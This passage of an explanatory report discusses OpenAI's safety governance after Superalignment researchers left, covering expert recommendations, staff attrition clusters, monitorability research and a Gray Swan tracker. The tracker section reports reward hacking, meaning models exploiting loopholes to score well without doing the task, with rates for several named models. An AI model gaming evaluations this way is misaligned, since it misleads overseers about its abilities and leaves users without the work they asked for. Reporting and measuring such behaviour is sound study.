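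The experts' recommendations for OpenAI included assessing risks before employees use a model widely and stopping leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. By November, OpenAI had introduced a review before wide internal use, but it has not announced the second change.

A newer tracker grades how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, a safety start-up, tested models for reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. This is some evidence that OpenAI can still train well-behaved models, but much weaker evidence about whether it would delay a badly behaved one. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, also chairs OpenAI's safety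 committee, though the start-up says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

### How the four predictions fared

Earlier studies suggested that a departed researcher's close collaborators would produce less. Baker and Gao kept publishing after most of their co-authors had left, but two people are too few to test that prediction. Nobody has compared the output of former Superalignment researchers who stayed at OpenAI with that of similar staff there.

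The prediction that exits cluster fits the evidence better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had 12 authors, and seven left OpenAI within nine months of its publication. At the 18% yearly attrition implied by SignalFire's figures, only one or two would have left. At least three of the seven went to Anthropic, which suggests recruitment. However, OpenAI had dismissed two of the seven and dissolved the team that most of the 12 belonged to, so turnover contagion is only one possible explanation for the cluster.

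No published record shows whether the people who remained raised fewer concerns after May 2024. The 2026 protest over Brockman's donations doesn't show this either, because objecting to political donations is different from objecting to a release.

Monitorability research grew mainly because OpenAI had started building models that reason in writing, and it would probably have grown even if Leike and Sutskever had stayed. Korbak and Balesni joined from outside, but Baker and Gao were already at OpenAI, so the growth did not come only from newcomers.
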